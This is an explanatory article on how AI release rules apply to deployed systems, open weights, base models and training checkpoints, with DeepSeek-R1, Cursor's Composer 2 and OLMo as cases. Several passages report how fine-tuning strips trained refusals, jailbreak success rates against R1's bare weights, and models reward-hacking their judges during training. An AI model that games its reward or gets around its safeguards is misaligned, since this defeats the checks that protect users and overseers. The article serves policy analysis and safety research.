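# What AI release rules cover: deployed systems, model weights and unfinished checkpoints

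## From training run to product: what can be released and when rules apply

AI release rules are the laws, regulations and company policies that set conditions on giving other people access to an AI model. They may require safety tests before a launch, a notice to a regulator, an export licence or a report after an accident. Most of them concern general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of task, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Drafters must decide what a rule applies to and which act triggers it. Both decisions are difficult because a company building a chatbot produces a series of usable files along the way, and someone else can continue the work from almost any of them.

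The vocabulary is unsettled too. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) collected definitions from regulations, standards and academic papers, and found 83 for "AI system" and related terms, compared with 43 for "AI model". They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, while a system is a model plus other parts, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The difference mattered in 2023, when Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, its underlying model. The authority lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures. Both the ban and the remedy applied to the service, and any personal data absorbed in training may well have stayed in the model.

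### From checkpoint to assistant

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight, which training adjusts. The trained weights and the architecture (the plan of how the units connect) are enough to run the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide the work into data collection, pre-training, post-training, system integration, deployment and later monitoring. They add that different developers sometimes carry out different stages. This division of work causes much of the difficulty for lawmakers.

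Most companies publish only the end result of this process, if anything, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released the weights from every stage of its Olmo 3 models, along with the data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) also gives the time each stage took, so the larger version, with 32 billion parameters (roughly the same as weights), is a useful example.

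In pre-training, the first stage, the model processes a huge body of text, and training adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Olmo 3 processed 5.5 trillion tokens, which took 9.5 days on 512 specialised chips and another 35 days on 1,024. During the run, the software regularly saves a copy of the weights, partly in case of a crash. This copy, called an intermediate checkpoint, runs like any other model but performs worse than the finished one.

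How much worse the copy is depends on how far training had progressed when it was saved. *How2Everything* (2026) reports scores for OLMo 2, an earlier model from the same laboratory with 7 billion parameters, on a test of writing how-to instructions. At training step 9,000, the checkpoint scored only 0.09. At step 187,000, a fifth of the way through pre-training, it scored 7.10, about two thirds of the 10.43 it reached at the end of pre-training. Midtraining, a short extra stage of training on selected data, then raised the score to 22.29, a larger gain than the whole of pre-training had produced.

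Olmo 3's midtraining consisted of two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, heavy in maths, code and question answering, and took about a day and a half. One more day of training extended the length of text the model can take in. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions in the same style. Nobody has yet trained it to follow instructions reliably, reason at length or refuse requests. The distinction between a base model and one trained to do these things has become somewhat less clear, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction examples and worked reasoning into the midtraining data.

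Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. The Olmo team did it in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning the model trains on example answers, in preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and in reinforcement learning it earns a reward for good answers, many of which a program can check. All this took about nine days, against 47 for everything before it, and a good part of the nine went on repeated attempts and crashes. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the base model scored 43.8. The final reasoning version, after a further 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips, scored 96.2. The two figures come from different test set-ups, so the gap is only a rough measure of what post-training added, but it is a large one. (It isn't always: in *How2Everything* the smallest OLMo 2 model did slightly worse after post-training than before.)

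Developers can train many models from one base model. The Olmo team made a "Think" line for step-by-step reasoning, an "Instruct" line for direct conversation and an "RL-Zero" line that went straight to reinforcement learning. Outsiders now study the intermediate checkpoints themselves. For example, *Represented but misread* (2026) compares the base models of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus with the checkpoints after each stage of post-training.

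A developer who fine-tunes a model can share just the changes, in a small add-on file called an adapter, instead of a full copy of the model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes, while an adapter for it with 100 million parameters takes up about 200 megabytes. The adapter works only when loaded with the base model, and it can add a new skill or remove a trained refusal.

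Distillation can spread a model's abilities even if nobody outside the company that built it has ever held its weights. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. Because distillation needs a teacher, it cannot by itself produce a model more capable than the best existing one.

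### What the hosted system adds

Most people use an AI model as part of a larger system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and connections to other applications. A deployed system is one that a company offers to its users. Users have hosted access if the model stays on the provider's servers and they reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). A model has open weights if anyone may download the weights, whether or not the training data and code are public.

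*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places these arrangements on a spectrum from internal use only, through hosted access, to full release, and puts the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public. The table shows why, using the lists of developer controls in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

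| Control | While the developer hosts the model | Once someone has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Run on every exchange | The user can switch them off |
| Monitoring and investigation | The developer can look for patterns of abuse | The developer has no view of use |
| Account limits and bans | The developer can slow or cut off a user | There is no account to ban |
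| Fixes | Reach everyone at once | Reach only those who install them |
| Watermarks and labels on output | The server adds them | The user can leave them out or strip them |
| Withdrawal | The developer can stop the model for everyone | Existing copies keep working |
| Trained refusals | Part of the weights | Travel with the weights, but further training can remove them |

Hosted models and openly released weights differ most in whether the developer can withdraw them. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic's hosted model Fable 5 answered a test request from the programmer Simon Willison (2026) at 6:57 p.m. Pacific time. His next request, a minute later, returned an error. Anthropic had suspended the model because of a US export-control order. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the suspension covered all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It restored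 general access on 1 July. A developer cannot suspend a model this way once other people have downloaded the weights. Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

Trained refusals are the one safeguard that stays with a model's weights after release, but users can remove them. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", the hobbyists' word for a model with its refusals removed, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A developer who tests only the model as shipped therefore doesn't learn what it can do after such changes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company made maliciously fine-tuned versions of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.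 OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even these versions stayed below the company's "High" risk level for biology, chemistry and cyberattacks.

Hosting a model doesn't fully protect its safeguards either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites 2024 research in which fine-tuning removed the safeguards from both Llama 2, an open model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's API. This is a fair reason not to treat downloads as the only danger, but a host can still inspect the training data a customer uploads and close the account. Open weights also have benefits that a hosted service can't match, such as allowing research on a model's internals and use with private data that must stay on site.

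### Training compute

Rules that single out the most powerful models usually do so by training compute: the total arithmetic that goes into training a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP). For an ordinary language model the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of one training step. Running a token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

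Heron, a hypothetical model, has 100 billion parameters and is trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is just over the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act and well under the 10²⁶ threshold common in American laws.

This number is appealing mostly for practical reasons. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) note that it combines model size and the amount of data in one figure, which developers can estimate fairly easily and can know before a large run because they have to book the chips in advance. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), from the Institute for Law & AI, adds that a high threshold spares small companies, universities and lone researchers. The paper also recommends using the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny,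 since compute does not measure how harmful a model is.

Even as a filter, the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is imperfect, as Heron shows. The run crosses it only after about 16.7 trillion tokens. A checkpoint from 15 trillion tokens, three quarters of the way through, has used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and falls below the threshold if a regulator counts only the compute used to train that checkpoint. The Commission also accepts estimates within 30 per cent, so if a developer honestly reports 1.2 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be above or below the threshold.

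Distillation avoids compute thresholds more thoroughly. Suppose another company trains a student with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of Heron's output. Training the student takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company must add the compute for generating private training data, about 2 × 10²³ FLOP here, but need not count the compute used to train Heron. The total is roughly a fortieth of the EU threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a related saving from model expansion, in which a developer grows a large model out of a smaller trained one, and uses figures of 20 to 76 per cent for the saving.

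Training thresholds also leave out inference, the computing done when people use a model. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a training threshold may match one above it if the user lets it reason for longer or try many times. Ord concedes that the gains level off, and that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference could not make good use of most of it. But developers keep raising the point at which this happens, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing threshold laws, found none that attaches any duty to inference. Self-reporting may be as serious a weakness in practice. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators rely on figures that companies report about themselves and have no independent technical means of checking them.

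### Which act brings a rule into force

A threshold determines which models a rule covers, and the scope trigger is the act that starts the duties. Suppose Heron's developer trains the base model, uploads its weights for anyone to download, and offers no chatbot or API.

The earliest possible trigger is the start of training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government before frontier training runs, with risk assessments to follow as systems grow more capable. Such a rule would apply to Heron before there is any file to publish, and would still apply if the developer never published it. It would miss someone who downloads the base model and finishes training it, because that person's own run is tiny.

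Export controls typically apply when something is transferred. If a rule covers the transfer of weights, it applies to uploading Heron, unless it exempts files that are open to everyone. It never applies to hosted access, however capable the model, because the weights aren't transferred.

A rule on services is the most likely to miss Heron, since its developer offers none. EU duties for models instead begin when a provider places a model on the market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) quotes the recital that excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before that point. The Commission's guidelines count a direct download, like an API, as a way of placing a model on the market, so a developer who uploads Heron as part of a commercial activity falls within the rule without running any service.

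Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only inside the organisation that built it. They observe that companies often use versions with fewer safeguards internally, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and that current rules take from product law the assumption that duties begin when a product enters the market. A rule triggered by internal use covers Heron if the developer's engineers use it in their work before the upload, but not if they only train and post it. The rule covers a company that downloads Heron for its own staff only if it extends beyond original developers.

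Capability is the most direct trigger and the hardest to apply. The EU Act uses a version of it, "high-impact capabilities", which it defines by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. With a base model, it is hard to decide what to test. Suppose a rule applies to models that score above 50 per cent on some test of dangerous skill, and Heron scores 30 as a base model and 60 after post-training. Testing the file as published would put Heron below the threshold. Testing it as OpenAI does, after hostile fine-tuning, would put the same weights above the threshold before anyone downloads them.

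This leaves two kinds of gap. The simpler one is an artefact the rule doesn't name. A law about "deployed systems" doesn't cover base models, checkpoints or adapters, and if that was an oversight, adding definitions would fix it. The other is a component that falls outside the rule until someone else completes it. For example, a second company might fine-tune Heron on a billion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a twenty-thousandth of the original run, and then offer the result as an assistant. A rule on large training runs that counts only a company's own compute wouldn't cover the second company, because its run is too small, and a rule on services wouldn't cover Heron's developer, because it hasn't offered one. Naming base models in the law wouldn't settle which of the two companies has to test the assistant.

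## Turning a base model into a finished one: DeepSeek-R1 and later cases

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the weights of a large base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, in December 2024. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model trained from the same base, which roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model of the time, o1, on mathematics. DeepSeek has described R1's training and cost in unusual detail, which makes it a good case for judging how much work it takes to turn a published base model into a finished one. Anyone else who downloaded the base model and had enough chips could have tried to do the same.

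The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model is a "mixture of experts", a network split into many sub-networks, only a few of which process each token, so each token uses 37 billion parameters. With that smaller number, the formula 6 × P × D gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

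### Reinforcement learning straight from the base

DeepSeek first built an experimental model, R1-Zero. Developers usually fine-tune a base model on example answers before reinforcement learning, but Guo, Yang and colleagues (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025) skipped this step because they suspected that human examples would limit the ways of reasoning the model could discover.

The model received questions in maths, coding, science and logic, with an instruction to write out its reasoning and then its answer. A program rewarded correct answers, which it checked against known results or, for code, by running tests. It gave a separate reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers, but none for the content of the reasoning. The team avoided using a second neural network as a judge because a model in training tends to find and exploit a judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward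 hacking.

For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and the training algorithm compared each response's reward, r, with those of the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A is called the advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, within limits on how far the model can drift. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to a problem are right, and each right answer earns 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, all earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that problem. So the method needs a base model that already solves some hard problems some of the time.

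This may be partly why it failed on DeepSeek's smaller models. The team mainly measured progress on AIME, an American maths competition for strong high-school students. A model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 16 billion made no real progress on it, and became repetitive as their answers grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve. Size isn't the only factor, however, since the same kind of training took Qwen2-Math-7B, a small maths model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to 22.3 per cent on AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own finished version.

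V3-Base's pre-training data also contained a lot of maths and code, and some of the web pages held answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say they didn't add these answers on purpose, but they accept that the base model had seen a good deal of worked reasoning before reinforcement learning began.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its responses became much longer, and words like "wait", "mistake" and "verify" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start. Some of the gain came from a change at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum response length and the scores jumped.

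### Where the example answers came in

R1-Zero was good at maths but unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese within a single answer. It also scored 46.6 on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions such as a length limit, which was below the base model's 58.6. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it in four steps.

1. The team fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. To get them, it had R1-Zero solve problems and kept the correct, legible solutions. Human annotators and V3, the company's ordinary chat model, then rewrote them.
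2. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems followed, as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. DeepSeek then fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were correct solutions generated with the model from step 2, and 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. According to the training settings in the paper, this round started from V3-Base again and not from the step 2 model.
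4. A final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning mixed checkable problems with general requests, which two reward models scored for helpfulness and safety. The team used these general requests only in the last 400 steps, since longer training on such scores led to reward hacking.

| Test | V3-Base | R1-Zero | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % solved | 15.6 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
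| Codeforces (competitive programming), rating | – | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| MMLU-Pro (hard academic questions) | 64.4 | 68.9 | 74.1 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 58.6 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of general answers) | – | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The AIME score for V3-Base was measured at the start of R1-Zero's training. Reinforcement learning without examples produced nearly all of R1's ability on AIME, and the first set of examples temporarily lowered it. The examples and the later reward models mostly made the model usable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1-Zero scored 75.8, higher than the final model's 71.5.

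General knowledge changed little between the base model and R1. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the base model scored 87.1 and R1 scored 90.8, so most of R1's knowledge of subjects such as law and history was already in the published base model.

Some of these scores may be inflated. The team removed test questions from the training data by matching exact strings of words, and concedes that paraphrased questions from tests released before 2024 could have remained. But R1 also solved 75 per cent of AIME 2025, which appeared after its training, so most of the improvement can't have come from memorised answers.

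### Five per cent of the bill

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives training time in hours on Nvidia's H800 chip. Pre-training took 2,664,000 GPU-hours and extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, so the base model took 2,783,000 in all. Turning the base model into the chat model V3 took only another 5,000, or 0.2 per cent of the total.

R1 needed far more. Guo and colleagues give 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating example answers and 41,000 for R1 itself, 147,000 in all. R1-Zero belongs in the sum because it wrote the first examples. Post-training as a share of the whole is then

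147,000 / (2,783,000 + 147,000) ≈ 5 per cent.

At the rental price of $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumes, the base model cost $5.57 million to train and $294,000 to finish. Someone who downloaded V3-Base would have had to pay only for the finishing. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses at least one-third of the original compute, and the finishing used far less than that.

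R1's post-training GPU-hours would convert to roughly 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP if reinforcement learning used the chips as efficiently as pre-training did. The true figure is probably lower, because chips tend to do less arithmetic per hour when they generate long answers. Either way, R1's total, including its base model, is around 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is well under the EU's compute threshold, although R1 was comparable to o1 on several tests.

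People often misread the famous dollar figures as the cost of building R1. The V3 total covers one official training run and excludes earlier research and small-scale trials of architectures, algorithms and data. The R1 total excludes preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which ran on a different type of chip. Guo and colleagues also describe two approaches they abandoned, one that scored each step of the reasoning and one that searched through possible solutions like a chess program. The cost table has no entry for these approaches, salaries or the human annotators.

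The compute used for the two models is also hard to separate. V3 learned some of its reasoning from an early model of the R1 series, and V3 also generated and judged training examples for R1. The figure of 5,000 hours for V3's post-training doesn't include the compute used to train that early model.

The $294,000 figure is best understood as the cost of running a known method once. This is arguably the more useful number for release rules, since a second team can read the paper and skip the approaches that failed. That team would still need people who can keep reinforcement learning stable on hundreds of chips.

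### Finishing someone else's model

DeepSeek itself completed models from other companies. It fine-tuned four Qwen models from Alibaba and two Llama models from Meta on the 800,000 examples from step 3, with no reinforcement learning. This is distillation, with R1's training pipeline as the teacher. The version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters then solved 72.6 per cent of AIME 2024, close to R1 itself. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9 per cent, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose chat model, managed 9.3. (A maths test suits these models, and on science questions GPT-4o was still well ahead of the smallest one.)

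The examples average about 5,400 tokens and total 4.3 billion, and DeepSeek trained on the full set two or three times. Training a 32-billion-parameter model this way takes at most about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train V3-Base.

To test whether R1's examples mattered, the team also trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B without them, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It scored 47.0 per cent on AIME, compared with 72.6 per cent for the version distilled from R1. Training on a strong model's answers therefore helped this small base model more than a long and expensive run of reinforcement learning did. A rule based only on how much compute the finisher used would not account for this difference.

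In 2026, a company finished and commercially released a model whose base came from a developer it had no connection with. Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2 in March. Users noticed references to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and asked for an explanation. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model and Cursor's own training for the rest.

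If he is right, Cursor spent three times as much compute as went into the base model it downloaded, whereas DeepSeek spent about a nineteenth as much on R1 as on its base, measured in GPU-hours. In May Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on the same Kimi checkpoint. handyai (2026), in the newsletter *Model Drop*, puts Cursor's share of the total compute for this model at 85 per cent, which would be more than five times what went into the base.

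These percentages appear to come from Cursor, which had a reason to stress its contribution because it had just faced questions about how much of the model was its own. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) reports Robinson's remark differently, as a quarter of the "pretraining" rather than of all compute. If that wording is accurate, Cursor's part included a lot of further pre-training, and the share that went on reinforcement learning is unknown. None of these accounts gives a figure in FLOP. The model's origin is more certain, since Cursor admitted it and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* names Kimi K2.5 as the base of both versions.

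The Decoder reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's internal coding test, against 44.2 for its predecessor and 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A company's test of its own product is weak evidence. Without a score for Kimi K2.5 on the same test, the results also don't show how much Cursor's training added.

### Is the base model becoming less important?

DeepSeek's figure of five per cent is from January 2025, and post-training has grown since. It was already growing then, as R1 took about thirty times as many GPU-hours of post-training as V3 did from the same base. One late reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3, an extra 21 days on 224 chips, took about 4,700 chip-days. That is nearly 12 per cent of the roughly 40,700 chip-days used for pre-training. If Cursor's figures are right, the finisher's share of the compute was three quarters or more.

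This is a serious objection to treating a base model as a nearly finished product. If finishing a base model properly costs more than making it did, publishing it gives away less than R1's cost implies, and only a well-funded company can finish it.

But the base model's share of the compute doesn't measure how much it contributes to the finished model's capability. By its own account, Cursor had enough computing power to exceed Moonshot's base training several times over, yet it twice started from Moonshot's weights. The Decoder describes having its own model as a strategic necessity for Cursor, which competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models. A free base with about a trillion parameters helped Cursor get one. DeepSeek's failures with small models also suggest that the base matters, because none of the reinforcement learning it tried could make up for a base that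 was too weak.

Developers can still finish a base model with little compute through distillation, if they can get a strong model's answers. The range of compute used for finishing seems most likely to have widened. Depending on the developer's goals, finishing can take a thousandth as much compute as the base model's training did, or several times as much.

This range matters for rules that count compute. Heron, the hypothetical model from the previous section, took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A company that finished it in DeepSeek's proportions would add about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the EU threshold if a regulator counted only that company's work. In the proportions Cursor claims for Composer 2, the company would add 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. The rule could therefore cover some companies that build an assistant from the same published file but not others.

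### How well safeguards survive publication

A base model has no trained refusals to remove, and whoever finishes it decides whether to add any. DeepSeek added them to R1 using a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts and answers labelled safe or unsafe, but the company's own tests show that much of the protection came from something other than this training.

DeepSeek checks each conversation on its hosted service against a keyword list, then uses V3 to determine whether to withdraw the answer in suspicious cases. Guo and colleagues tested R1 with and without this filter on 1,120 questions about crime, discrimination and other harms, using GPT-4o to grade the answers. They then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

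| Unsafe answers | Plain questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| V3, weights only | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| V3 with the hosted filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| R1, weights only | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with the hosted filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |

The third row shows what a person who downloads R1 gets. R1's score with the filter is low partly because the hosted system rejected 87 per cent of the jailbreak prompts outright. V3 and R1 share a base model, so the large difference between their weights-only scores must come from post-training. Testing the base model or V3 would not have revealed that difference.

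All of this concerns people who only type prompts, but anyone with the weights can also train the model further. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, that a few minutes of training on a few dozen examples can remove a model's safeguards, and that current tamper-resistance techniques don't prevent this. It adds that a change this small falls below any compute threshold for modified models.

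Developers have tried two responses to this. One is to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the base model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted relearning the missing material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. Their resistance was more than ten times better than that of safeguards added after pre-training.

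Filtering is the one safeguard here that works on a bare base model, so it is especially relevant to releases like V3-Base, but it has limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The attack was also small by the standards of a company that finishes models, since DeepSeek's set of example answers alone was about fourteen times as large. Filtering also suits specific facts better than general skills. It's hard to see how a developer could filter out the ability to attack computer networks and keep the ability to program.

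The other response is to attack the model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, its researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain that they used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They trained it with web browsing for biology and on hacking exercises for cybersecurity. The trained model was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" risk level. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss added at most a little capability in biology.

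The result of such a test depends on how good the attackers are and when they try, and it can change quickly. V3, the finished model released with V3-Base, solved 39.2 per cent of AIME 2024. A month later R1, which was also built from V3-Base, solved twice as many problems. DeepSeek could have predicted this because it already had an early R1-type model when it published V3-Base, but an outside tester with only the methods that were public in December 2024 probably couldn't have. OpenAI's result likewise holds for the training methods of mid-2025, but the weights will remain available as long as anyone keeps a copy.

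### What the recipient still has to supply

A strong base model gives its recipient the expensive part of general knowledge, along with abilities that show up only now and then until further training makes them reliable. It saves the recipient trillions of tokens of data and, in V3-Base's case, about 2.8 million GPU-hours. (Someone who receives a checkpoint from the middle of pre-training would have to finish that stage as well.)

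The recipient needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. For maths and code this means problems with checkable answers, and DeepSeek's collection was fairly small, with 26,000 maths questions and 17,000 programming tasks among its main sets. Programs can't check writing or advice in the same way, so DeepSeek used human-verified examples and reward models, and had to stop training early before the model learned to exploit the reward models. It is therefore easier to finish a model for one narrow, checkable skill than to turn it into a pleasant general assistant. Some dangerous skills are also narrow and checkable. For example, a program can check whether an attempt to break into a test server has worked.

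Chips are the other large cost, unless the recipient can train on another model's outputs. R1-Zero's training run used 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, which many companies and some universities could manage. The recipient decides whether to add refusals, output filters, monitoring and account controls, and the model will work without any of them.

Model weights are often published with incomplete documentation. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, looked at the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a model card, a page describing the model, but only 21.2 per cent had a policy on acceptable use. Developers seldom explained which other models had shaped a model's behaviour through distillation or generated data, so someone who builds on it can't tell where its refusals came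 from or whether they were ever tested. The public can also be unaware of a finished product's origins. Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi only after users had found traces of Kimi in it.

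## Intermediate checkpoints: Pythia, OLMo and a leaked Mistral model

DeepSeek and Cursor both started from complete base models, so someone had already paid for all of the pre-training. The recipient of weights saved partway through pre-training has more work to do. How much more depends on when the developer saved them, what else is in the file, and whether the recipient wants to finish the run as planned.

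### What a checkpoint contains

The weights alone are enough to run a model or fine-tune it. Resuming pre-training exactly where it stopped takes more, because the training software also remembers its recent steps. The part of the software that adjusts the weights is called the optimizer. In Adam, a very common one, each adjustment is roughly

change in weight = −learning rate × m / √v

Here m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, which measure how the model's error responds to a change in that weight, and v is a running average of their squares. The learning rate sets the overall size of the steps. The optimizer state consists of the m and v for every weight. For Heron, whose weights take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, storing m and v at four bytes each would add 800 gigabytes. A full training state also records how far the run has got through its data and its learning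 rate schedule.

Developers don't always publish all this. In February 2025, a user called rahuln wanted to continue pre-training the original OLMo model and asked where to find these files, because the old links no longer seemed to work (rahuln, 2025, *Optimizer and trainer states for OLMo-7B (Feb. 2024)*). Losing the optimizer state is inconvenient but probably doesn't prevent further training. The averages mostly reflect recent steps, so a new run can rebuild them during a short warm-up with a low learning rate. The recipient also needs training code and suitable data, though not necessarily the original data.

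Resuming training from a checkpoint is routine when everything needed is available. For example, *ArchSpace* (2026), a paper on model architectures, restored the weights and optimizer state of a pre-training checkpoint, warmed up for 200 updates and trained on about 10 billion more tokens so that the model could handle longer text.

### Why the end of training matters so much

Developers usually raise the learning rate quickly at the start of training and lower it later. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues raised it to 6 × 10⁻⁴ over 2,000 steps, then gradually lowered it to about a tenth of that. *ArchSpace* lowered it in the final 20 per cent of updates. The usual explanation is that a high rate makes fast progress but keeps overshooting, while a lower one lets the weights settle. A checkpoint from the middle of a run may therefore perform worse than it would after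 a little more training at a falling rate.

The training data also often changes near the end. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model, in March 2026. According to its *Model Card for Olmo Hybrid (7B)*, Ai2 used about 97.5 per cent of the token budget for ordinary pre-training, then midtrained the model on 100 billion tokens with a data mix similar to Olmo 3's.

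The smallest OLMo 2 model, like the 7-billion-parameter one, improved more on the how-to test during midtraining than during all of pre-training. *How2Everything* reports that the smaller model's score was 1.59 at the end of pre-training and 6.39 after midtraining. Pre-training covered four trillion tokens. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes three midtraining branches, with published checkpoints up to 47 billion tokens after pre-training, so each branch added only a little over 1 per cent to the number of pre-training tokens.

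Because the data and the learning rate both change in midtraining, we can't tell from these scores which mattered more. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 gained 1.2 points between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through pre-training and 1.6 in the last fifth, before midtraining began. This hints that the learning rate matters, but it is only one model on one test. Late training doesn't change everything, though. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, which examines what models report about themselves, the midtraining checkpoints behaved much like those from the end of pre-training.

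### The public series

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Pythia in 2023 to let outsiders study how language models learn. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pythia* that most earlier work on this had used private models or checkpoints. They trained models of eight sizes, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. Each of the 16 models has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and the rest 1,000 steps apart. They counted 8 checkpoints for BLOOM and 2 for OPT, two other public series of the time.

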